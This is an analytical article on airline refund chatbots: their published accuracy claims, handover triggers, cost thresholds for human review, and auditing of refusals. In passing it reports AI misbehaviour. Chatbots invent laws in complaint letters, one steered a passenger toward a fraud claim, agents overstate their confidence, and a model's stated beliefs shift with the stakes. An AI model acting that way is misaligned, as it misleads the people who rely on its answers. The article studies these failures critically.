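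AWS reports an 80% containment rate and a 94% accuracy rate for Ryanair's new system. It doesn't define accuracy, and a Ryanair manager quoted on the same page calls the 94% a "success rate". If 6% of the system's 120,000 daily answers were wrong, it would give 7,200 wrong answers a day, but nobody outside the airline can tell whether those errors concern minor details or refunds. The system had produced 10 million answers since October 2024, which is only 83 days' worth at 120,000 a day, so the daily figure must be recent or a peak.

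The cost figures are also unclear. AWS gives the same figure, a 70% reduction, for both customer service agents per passenger carried and customer contacts per passenger carried. Having fewer agents saves the airline money, but fewer contacts could mean either that fewer passengers have problems or that fewer of them get through.

Before choosing a model, Ryanair tested five of them on 12,000 questions from real customers, a step other airlines could copy. Testing on real questions avoids the main weakness of simulated customers, provided that somebody has worked out the correct answers. AWS reported a 25% improvement in accuracy, without giving the starting accuracy or a separate score for refunds.

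Published claims about customer satisfaction have even less evidence behind them. Delta reports "strong customer satisfaction" over thousands of interactions but gives no figure. In Cognigy's *AI AGENTS FOR AIRLINES*, a Frontier manager says that customers were more willing to recommend the airline and that enquiries took less time than by phone, but also gives no figures.

No published figure for Air India, Ryanair, Delta, Lufthansa or Frontier measures the rate of wrongful refusals. An airline could estimate its rate by rechecking 400 randomly chosen refusals. If 20 were wrong, the rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. At ten minutes a case, one employee could do this in under two weeks.

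### Storms, languages and the middle of the night

The best argument for automation is that requests surge on some days. Lufthansa's AI agents handle more than 16 million conversations a year, or about 44,000 on an average day, and more than 375,000 on the busiest days. An airline could not realistically keep enough staff to handle eight times the usual number of requests.

Air Canada staff used to need about ten minutes to rebook each passenger, PhocusWire reports. When a snowstorm hit eastern Canada in February 2024, software rebooked 11,500 travellers, and less than 10% of them needed help from an employee. At ten minutes each, rebooking all of them by hand would have taken about 1,900 hours, or 240 eight-hour shifts, while the remaining seats filled up. Most of these passengers were surely better off with a fast, slightly imperfect answer than with a perfect one the next day.

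That software is a rebooking system, not a chatbot. The 10% figure covers people who needed help with a new flight and doesn't measure how many would have preferred a refund.

Chatbots also help people whom call centres serve badly. Ryanair's chatbot answers questions in seven languages, and a passenger who lands at 2 a.m. can use it when no employee is on duty. It now replies in 2.9 seconds on average, down from 18. The system uses machine translation for the six languages other than English, and a mistranslated "unless" could turn a conditional refusal into an absolute one. AWS publishes no accuracy figures by language.

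Frontier, which went furthest in replacing phone support, stopped offering it in November 2022, saying that most customers preferred digital channels. In 2024 it restored live phone support for members of its loyalty programme and for anyone who had flown in the past 24 hours or would fly in the next 24. Other passengers can request a callback. A spokesperson said most enquiries were easy to handle by chat but people sometimes needed or preferred the phone.

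### Who paid for the survey

Surveys mostly find that passengers want to talk to a person, but many of the companies running them have a commercial interest in the result. In a 2022 survey of 4,800 travellers by Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other companies, customers preferred a human in 77% of cases. Cielo, which lets callers pay to skip the phone queue, also found a preference for voice calls in its own research, its founder Johnny Bosche told PhocusWire.

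Both findings may well be right, but in 2022 most people had never used a chatbot built on a modern language model, and a stated preference can differ from what people do when the phone queue is an hour long. The figure that half of Air India's customers try AI.g first is better evidence of behaviour, though it covers only one airline and comes from that airline's supplier.

The British consumer group Which?, which has less commercial interest in the answer, surveyed more than 4,000 airline passengers in 2024. It gave Ryanair a customer service score of +28 and Wizz Air +13, against an average of +52. Ryanair's new AI system started that October, after the survey came out, so it did not affect the score. Ryanair's low score is consistent with AWS's description of the old chatbot.

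Qualtrics, which sells customer survey software, found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, CNBC reported on 1 April 2026. The figure covers customer service in general, so it is weak evidence for or against airline chatbots. The rest saw some benefit, but they could include a passenger who got a quick and polite but incorrect refusal.

### Official complaints

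The US Department of Transportation publishes complaints against airlines in its *Air Travel Consumer Report*, sorted by airline and by subject, with refunds and customer service as separate subjects. Neither subject separates refusals by a chatbot from refusals by an employee, and a passenger wrongly refused a refund in a chat could reasonably choose either.

The totals also follow events unrelated to chatbots. Refunds became by far the largest subject of complaint in 2020, when airlines cancelled huge numbers of flights and many offered vouchers. An airline that introduced a chatbot that spring would have seen its refund complaints rise sharply however well the chatbot worked.

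Refund complaints should also be compared with the number of refund requests an airline refused. Suppose airline A receives 60 refund complaints a month and airline B receives 20. If A refused 30,000 requests and B refused 2,000, B's refusals led to complaints five times as often. The department can divide complaints by the number of passengers, but it doesn't publish how many refund requests each airline refused. Even with that number, a low rate could mean that refusals were usually correct or that passengers usually believed them.

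Individual complaints are still useful, because a few that describe the same wrong answer can lead an investigator to a faulty rule. In a September 2026 column, the consumer advocate Elliott argues that automated non-answers exist to make travellers give up, and that companies keep the savings from automation while customers bear the risk. The second point fairly describes what happened to Jake Moffatt before he went to the tribunal. The first is a claim about airlines' motives, which complaints to a consumer advocate can't establish, and people who got a quick refund from a chatbot have no reason to write in.

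### Letters written by a passenger's chatbot

Passengers now use AI to complain to companies too. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Using AI to write complaint letters?*, describes requests for help that read like aggressive legal briefs. Some cite laws that don't exist, and nearly all end with inflated demands and a deadline. Companies often ignore them, she writes, and a few travellers end up worse off.

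In one of her cases, a cruise passenger regretted buying a $25,000 ring on board and asked the chatbot Claude about it. Because of how the passenger framed the question, Claude concluded that she was a victim of fraud and told her to dispute the charge with her credit card company. An airline passenger whose refund was correctly refused could get similar encouragement by asking whether the airline had cheated them.

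Couch-Friedman takes up problems that travellers have failed to resolve themselves, so she sees the letters that didn't work. A traveller whose AI-written letter correctly cites the three-hour rule and gets the airline to pay has no need to contact her. Her cases are good evidence that chatbots invent laws, but they are a poor guide to how often AI-written letters fail.

These letters may also make complaint figures harder to interpret. A complaint that used to take an evening to write now takes two minutes, so the number of complaints could rise even if airlines' conduct stays the same. Some of the extra complaints would be baseless, but others would come from passengers who were wrongly refused and previously would not have complained.

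### United's ban on passengers' AI agents

A passenger's AI agent could monitor a booking, notice that the airline had moved the flight by four hours, and request a refund. United became the first US airline to ban such agents on 11 November 2026, according to *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026).

United's contract of carriage now prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything from the airline. The ban covers AI assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act even partly on their own, whether or not the passenger or someone else supervises or approves their actions. United is also restricting access through travel agencies and websites that compare fares.

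United's first reason is that passengers who share their login details with an outside AI assistant may expose sensitive information, and the assistant may buy things, change the account or spend frequent flyer miles without their intending it. Its second is that the assistant could break federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items.

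The first reason is serious, since an agent that misreads a request could cancel a ticket the passenger wanted to keep and cause a dispute over who was responsible. The second applies to check-in and has little to do with refunds. United could have banned agents from checking passengers in and still let them submit refund claims.

Airline analyst Henry Harteveldt pointed to other motives for United's ban on AI agents, telling CBS News that the airline didn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers and wanted to avoid the cost of a surge in flight searches by AI. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the ban could also apply to tools that search for seats available with miles, because its definition includes software that only searches for flights.

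The ban's immediate effect on bookings is probably small. On quarterly earnings calls, travel executives saw big prospects for personal AI assistants but few bookings so far, according to PhocusWire's *United Airlines News*. The effect on refunds could matter more in the long run. Passengers can apparently still ask a chatbot what they are owed and send the claim themselves, and United must still pay refunds required by federal law. But the ban rules out an agent that would check every schedule change and keep asking for refunds, which could have found many that passengers now miss.

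## When the chatbot should hand the case to a person

Few passengers contest a wrongful refusal, so it matters which cases the chatbot passes to an employee before anyone complains. Operators choose these cases by setting triggers, which are conditions under which the chatbot hands over the conversation.

### Published triggers

The airline policy in *τ-bench* is the strictest. It allows a transfer only when the agent has no means of handling the request, so a passenger who simply wants to talk to a person doesn't qualify. Under the policy, even a human agent can't change the number of passengers on a booking.

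Companies that serve real customers use other triggers. Southwest's assistant may ask a passenger to clarify a request at most twice before turning to an employee, and it hands over safety and legal matters immediately, according to Salesforce's *Southwest Airlines® gives every traveler always-on service with Agentforce* (2026). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends bringing in a person after repeated failures and for risky actions. Fin, an AI customer support agent sold to businesses, hands over by default when customers clearly ask for a person, show strong anger or keep repeating themselves.

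A dash in this table means that the published rules don't mention the situation:

| Situation | τ-bench | OpenAI's guide | Southwest | Fin's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot do what the customer asks | Transfer | Transfer | Callback | — |
| The agent does not understand the customer | — | Transfer after several attempts | Transfer after two questions | Offer a person after three repetitions |
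| The customer asks for a person | — | — | — | Transfer |
| The customer is angry | — | — | — | Offer a person or transfer |
| The stakes are high | — | Large refunds, cancelled orders, payments | Safety and legal matters | — |
| The customer disputes a refusal | — | — | — | — |

None of the four mentions a disputed refusal. Under OpenAI's guide, an agent would need a person's approval to grant a $1,200 refund but could refuse the refund on its own. At Southwest, a passenger who cites the federal refund rule might reach an employee at once because citing the rule sounds like a legal matter, while one who writes "that doesn't seem fair" might not.

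A dispute is a useful trigger for handing a case to a person because it is evidence that the refusal was wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and that objections come from one in ten of the wrongly refused passengers and one in fifty of the others. About 22 passengers object, and three of them are right, so a disputed refusal is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 3% for all refusals. But the other 27 wrongly refused passengers don't object, so an airline also needs triggers that don't depend on an objection.

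One reason to hand a case to a person is that the passenger's entitlement is unclear, for example because the written policy has a gap. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard for how people and AI agents work together. Under it, an agent can decline to decide and give a category of reason, such as conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. The software then opens a case for an employee. If an agent often declines for the same reason, the operator learns that a rule is unclear or a tool is missing.

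CHAP also lets an agent put a short question to an employee without handing over the conversation. In its example, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling only one. An airline's agent could ask the same kind of question about a passenger with two trips. The question comes with a default answer in case nobody replies in time. For refunds, a safe default would leave the booking unchanged and the request open. If the default were to refuse, passengers owed a refund would lose money whenever staff were too busy to reply.

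The chatbot should also hand over cases that involve grave circumstances. Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* suggests writing rules for vulnerable customers and sensitive subjects. For an airline, these would include bereavement, serious illness, disability and passengers stranded overnight. These cases often need human judgement, and a stranded family may lose far more than the fare. The booking shows some of them, such as a wheelchair request or a cancelled last flight of the day, so the airline needn't wait for the passenger to mention them.

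### Reasons to hand over less

Fin advises businesses to offer a handover to a person sparingly, because most customers accept even when the chatbot could have solved the problem. That is sound advice for questions about baggage sizes, where an unnecessary handover wastes an employee's time and a missed one does little harm. But when the chatbot refuses a refund, a missed handover can cost the passenger the whole fare.

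Software products also differ in whether the operator can block a handover. In Fin, a rule can cause or prevent a handover, though Fin may still hand over a customer who clearly asks for a person. According to Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules*, the rules in the company's customer service agent can add handovers but not block them.

Targets can have the same effect as a blocking rule. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude* suggests that operators aim for 95% escalation accuracy, which takes into account conversations that should have gone to a person but didn't, and a 70–80% deflection rate (also called the containment rate). Suppose 350 of 1,000 conversations need a person. An airline that keeps 80% away from its staff passes on only 200, so at least 150 customers who need a person don't get one, and the airline misses the accuracy target. Containment is also much easier to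 measure than missed escalations.

### Early and late handovers at Alibaba

The best field evidence on handovers comes from online shopping. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its main marketplace. The company randomly chose 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The AI dealt only with standard requests. Workers could take over a chat at any time, and monitoring software alerted them when the AI could not handle the chat or the customer seemed frustrated.

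Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 chats that the AI started with similar chats that people handled from beginning to end:

| Who or what prompted the handover | Chats | Customers who came back within a week about the same issue | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, because the request was beyond the AI | 4,879 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The worker's own judgement | 1,362 | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
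| Software, because the customer was frustrated | 954 | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| No handover | 3,874 | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

Workers who took over from the AI rescued chats after technical failures, but not chats with frustrated customers. They sent frustrated customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and did less to find out what was wrong or suggest solutions. The researchers think the workers saw the chats with frustrated customers as lost causes because the software usually alerted them late.

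Lateness is only part of the explanation. Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the types of handover. The researchers could match chats on 12 features but not on how angry the customer would become, so they compared frustrated customers with a group that included many calm ones, who would have given better ratings anyway. Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on other chats but a flat fee per chat for the standard requests, which gave them little reason to spend time on an angry customer. The same fee applied after technical failures, so it can't explain the whole difference.

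Anger is a poor trigger for handing a refund case to a person, because the chatbot has usually refused the refund by the time the passenger is angry. If an employee checks a doubtful refusal before the passenger sees it, the conversation is still calm and the chatbot has nothing to take back.

Early handover also matters when the chatbot can change bookings itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents estimate their own uncertainty, notes that handing over is most valuable before an agent commits to an action. An employee can do much more for a passenger who still has a seat than for one whose booking the chatbot has already cancelled.

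### When a check is worth its cost

An airline can also decide by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that a refusal is wrong, L the passenger's loss if it is, and c the cost of having an employee check it. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check by somebody who always finds the right answer, the cost is c. A person should therefore check the refusal when

p × L > c, or p > c / L.

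In a hypothetical case where an employee costs the airline $48 an hour and needs ten minutes to review a refusal, each review costs $8. For a $550 fare, the threshold is 8/550, so a person should review any refusal with more than about a 1.5% chance of being wrong.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a threshold of this kind has the lowest expected cost if the agent's confidence matches its real accuracy. Their agent acts alone only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, which is 98.5% here. They also show that the cost grows with any consistent error in the agent's confidence. An agent that overrates its accuracy by three points would issue refusals on its own with up to a 4.5% chance of being wrong, instead of 1.5%.

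Employees also make mistakes, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental monitoring, includes the reviewer's errors in the cost of review. Suppose an employee decides 5% of cases wrongly and the airline counts a refund paid by mistake as heavily as a wrongful refusal. Each review of a $550 case then costs $8 plus 5% of $550, or $35.50, and the threshold rises to about 6.5%. If only 3% of the chatbot's refusals are wrong, sending them all to this employee would add more errors than it removed.

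The same reasoning applies to unclear rules. If a chatbot is very unsure whether insurance covers a father's death, the question has to go to someone with the authority to say what the rule means, because passing it to an employee who can only guess achieves little.

During a storm, there may be more doubtful refusals than employees can check. Under the cost rule, they should first check the cases with the largest expected saving, p × L − c. A refusal on a $900 ticket with a 3% chance of error (an expected saving of $19) goes ahead of one on a $120 ticket with a 20% chance of error ($16). *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a review can still change the outcome. For example, a dispute over the last seat on tonight's flight should be reviewed before a refund that can wait until morning.

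### Whose losses count

The 1.5% threshold counts the passenger's whole loss. An airline that counts only the losses it hears about will get a different answer. If one in ten wrongly refused passengers objects, the expected loss falls to a tenth and the threshold rises tenfold:

| Fare | Wrongly refused passengers who object | Check the refusal if its chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| $550 | All | 1.5% |
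| $550 | One in ten | 14.5% |
| $120 | All | 6.7% |
| $120 | One in ten | 67% |

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's refusals are wrong. If the airline counts every passenger's loss, it should check all refusals of $550 and $120 fares, but if it counts only the losses of passengers who object, it should check none of them. The airline can reach the second result in good faith by estimating the cost of errors from its complaint records.

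Even the 14.5% figure is generous, because it is calculated as if an objection cost the airline as much as the refusal cost the passenger. Most of what the airline pays after an objection is money it already owed, and if the passenger doesn't object, the airline keeps the fare. An airline that cared only about this month's accounts would have no reason to check refusals, since each error it found would cost it $8 and a refund.

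This is a strong argument against leaving the rule entirely to the airline. A regulator could require a minimum number of checks or make airlines publish how often their refusals are wrong. It could also make airlines pay more for errors. If one in ten passengers objects, a payment of ten times the fare for each successful objection would bring the airline's threshold back to 1.5%, but payments that large would also attract false claims.

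The rule also protects holders of cheap tickets least, even if the airline counts everybody's losses. A refusal on a $120 ticket has to be more than four times as doubtful as one on a $550 ticket before a person reviews it, although $120 may matter more to someone who chose the cheapest fare. An airline could correct for this by using the same L for every ticket.

Software tends to repeat its mistakes, which is a better reason than fairness to check refusals on cheap tickets. If a faulty rule wrongly denies refunds to 5,000 passengers who each paid $120, they lose $600,000 in total, and one $8 check could expose the rule. The value of checking a refusal therefore includes the benefit to other passengers affected by the same rule.

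### Models that know when to defer

The cost rule requires a value for p, but the agent's own confidence may be a poor source for it. On Princeton's airline tasks, agents' confidence scores did a poor job of separating successes from failures. Salesforce says its agents can recognise questions that are too complex for them, such as the tax effects of withdrawing retirement savings. A tax question is easy to recognise by its subject, but a refund request with one wrong fact in it looks like any other.

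DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each situation, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same company. Two other models preferred to escalate at any accuracy. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and situation.

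Some models benefited more than others from being told about costs. When told that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%, and 87.1% if it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but reached 78.8% when it was also allowed to reason. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision it hadn't seen in training.

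The trained model depended on being given the accuracy figure, though, and when the researchers left it out, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. In a refund chat, nobody supplies that figure. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B are also small models, and none of the decisions in the study concerned refunds. An airline should therefore test its own agent's threshold and take p from records of how often each type of refusal has been wrong, not from the agent's own estimate.

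*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes another way for such decisions to go wrong. The researchers first ask a model how likely something is, based only on the evidence. They average five answers, then open a new conversation that adds the possible actions and the stakes of each, and ask again. Because the evidence is the same, any change in the probability means the stakes have distorted the model's belief. An airline could run this test on its refund agent. If the agent thinks a passenger is probably owed $550 but lowers that probability once its instructions mention the airline's refund costs, the airline has found a cause of wrongful refusals that would be hard to see in a transcript.

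The same researchers also train models to detect when they lack the information to decide and to name what is missing. For a refund, that might be the original departure time. A chatbot that asks for it may not need to hand the case to a person.

### Letting the chatbot grant but not refuse

A simpler proposal avoids estimating p. The chatbot may approve refunds, but only a person may refuse one.

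Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has worked in a similar way for years. When visitors apply to extend their stay, software approves the eligibility of routine cases and sends the rest to officers, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The software never refuses an application or recommends refusal, and officers approve most of the cases they receive. For visa applications, IRCC found that simple files went through the eligibility check 87% faster (IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022)). Officers still carry out the security checks, even when the software has approved eligibility.

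Several US states don't let health insurers, which often decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment, leave refusals to AI alone. Texas bars AI from deciding that a treatment is not medically necessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). In Washington, only licensed or otherwise qualified health professionals may make that decision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). From January 2027, Georgia will let AI take part in decisions but not issue a refusal before a qualified person has acted, the National Law Review reports.

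Refusing a refund is less serious than refusing an operation, so the case for having airline employees check refusals depends more on cost. At the same illustrative $8 per check and $550 per refund, checking 10,000 refusals a month costs $80,000. If 3% are wrong and the employees catch every one, 300 passengers recover a total of $165,000. If 1% are wrong, passengers recover $55,000, less than the checks cost. Checking also delays correct answers that the chatbot could have given in seconds, and someone deciding whether to travel tomorrow may prefer a quick no.

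The main benefit of sending every refusal to an employee is that it protects passengers who would never object. It would also stop an airline from saving money by letting its chatbot refuse more readily, since each refusal would take up an employee's time. However, if the airline rewards the chatbot for handling cases without an employee, the chatbot is under pressure to grant too much, because it can end a conversation only by granting the request. The airline would have to limit this with program checks on refunds, which work well against forbidden payments.

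An airline could also evade the rule without explicitly refusing a request, by having its chatbot offer a travel credit, ask for another document, or link to a page on fare conditions until the passenger gave up. The rule would only work if it covered every conversation in which a passenger asks for money and leaves without it.

Letting the chatbot refuse some refunds alone seems better than a blanket rule. It could do so when every relevant fact comes from the airline's records, a program has checked each ground for a refund, and past audits show that this type of refusal is almost always correct. For example, a passenger who changed their mind two months after booking a flight that is running on schedule would get an immediate answer. Refusals that depend on the passenger's reason, an unclear clause or a recent schedule change would go to a person, as would any that the passenger disputes.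 A new chatbot has no audit record, so at first all its refusals would go to a person.

### Giving the employee a real decision

People who check machines' decisions may simply confirm them. If 3% of refusals are wrong, an employee sees about 32 correct refusals for each wrong one, and agreeing takes one click. Mario Bellissimo, a Canadian immigration lawyer, told the news site Daily Hive about an application whose refusal reasons had exactly the same timestamp as its processing, and questioned whether anyone had reviewed it. The immigration department replied that its tools don't refuse applications or recommend refusal. One timestamp doesn't settle whether a person reviewed the application, but it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to verify that people make the decisions, even when the rules require it.

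Some handovers don't reach an employee. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic tests, defines escalation strictly for customer service. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket that a specialist will handle, promises that a person will get in touch, or links directly to a live chat with one. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a general support page doesn't count, although a staffed phone line is enough under US law.

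Fin warns that if no staff are online, a customer may be refused and have no one to turn to. For refunds, an airline can avoid this by recording the request as open, noting when the passenger made it, and telling them when to expect an answer.

The employee who takes over the case needs the facts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent should pass on: the original request word for word, what it has done and failed to do, the reason for the handover with evidence, the full state of the task, and a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion. For a refund, the evidence would include the schedule at the time of booking and every later change. If the record contains only "customer unhappy with non-refundable fare", the employee will probably repeat the refusal.

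Showing employees the chatbot's suggested decision is risky, because seeing "refuse" at the top of the screen encourages them to agree. Utah's insurance law, which applies from January 2027, requires health professionals to base refusals on their own judgement and not let the AI's recommendation dictate them. An airline could show employees the booking and the request first, and the chatbot's recommendation only after they have recorded their own decision.

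An employee also needs time and the power to pay. Moffatt reached an Air Canada representative who accepted that the chatbot had misled them, but still didn't get the money. At Alibaba, workers handled about three chats at once for a fee per chat. An employee on similar terms would lose income by spending ten minutes on a flight's history, and one whose manager counted refunds against them would have a reason to refuse. An airline can test its review process by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to the employees' queue. If employees uphold most of these, the process isn't catching the chatbot's mistakes.

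Outsiders need some of this information too. Colorado requires organisations that use AI in health insurance reviews to tell the state what qualifications the reviewers have and whether a person must approve a refusal, and to explain how they keep records for audits, according to the law published by the Colorado General Assembly. The US airline refund rules contain no comparable duty.

### Checking refusals at random

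Any set of escalation triggers will miss some wrongful refusals. Fin suggests that staff mark whether each handover needed a person, which identifies unnecessary handovers but not cases the chatbot should have handed over and didn't. To find those, the airline has to check refusals that led to neither a handover nor a complaint.

A modest random sample is enough to audit refusals. Suppose an airline checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no errors. If 1% of all its refusals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The airline can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the size of an error-free sample gives nearly the same limit. At $8 a check, the audit costs $2,400.

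Finding no errors in a sample of 300 cases would justify letting the chatbot refuse $550 refunds alone, because the upper limit on the error rate would be below the 1.5% threshold. One error would raise that limit to about 1.6%, and the airline would need to check more cases before deciding.

The airline's audit sample should include chats that passengers abandoned and chats in which the chatbot offered a credit to someone who had asked for money, because the records may not show these as refusals. The airline also has to check different types of refusal separately. Suppose a translation error makes the chatbot wrongly refuse every refund request in one language, and these make up 0.5% of all refusals. A random sample of 300 refusals would have a 22% chance of missing all of them. In a month with 50,000 refusals, the audit could then find no errors even though 250 passengers had been wrongly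 denied refunds.

The people who check a case shouldn't know what the chatbot decided. When Wang and colleagues tested software that had scored the workers' messages, two trained assistants independently rated 500 randomly chosen chats without seeing the software's scores, then settled their disagreements by discussion. An airline's auditors could likewise judge each case from the booking, the flight's history and the law.

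Auditors also miss some wrong refusals, and the airline can measure how often by including refusals it knows are wrong among those they review. If auditors catch only 80% of these, finding no wrong refusals in a sample of 300 shows that the true rate is below about 1.2%, not 1%.

When the audit finds an error, the airline should pay that passenger, then search its records for every request it refused for the same reason and pay anyone else it owes, including people who accepted the refusal months ago. The audit checks only a sample, so one error in 300 refusals suggests roughly 170 among 50,000.
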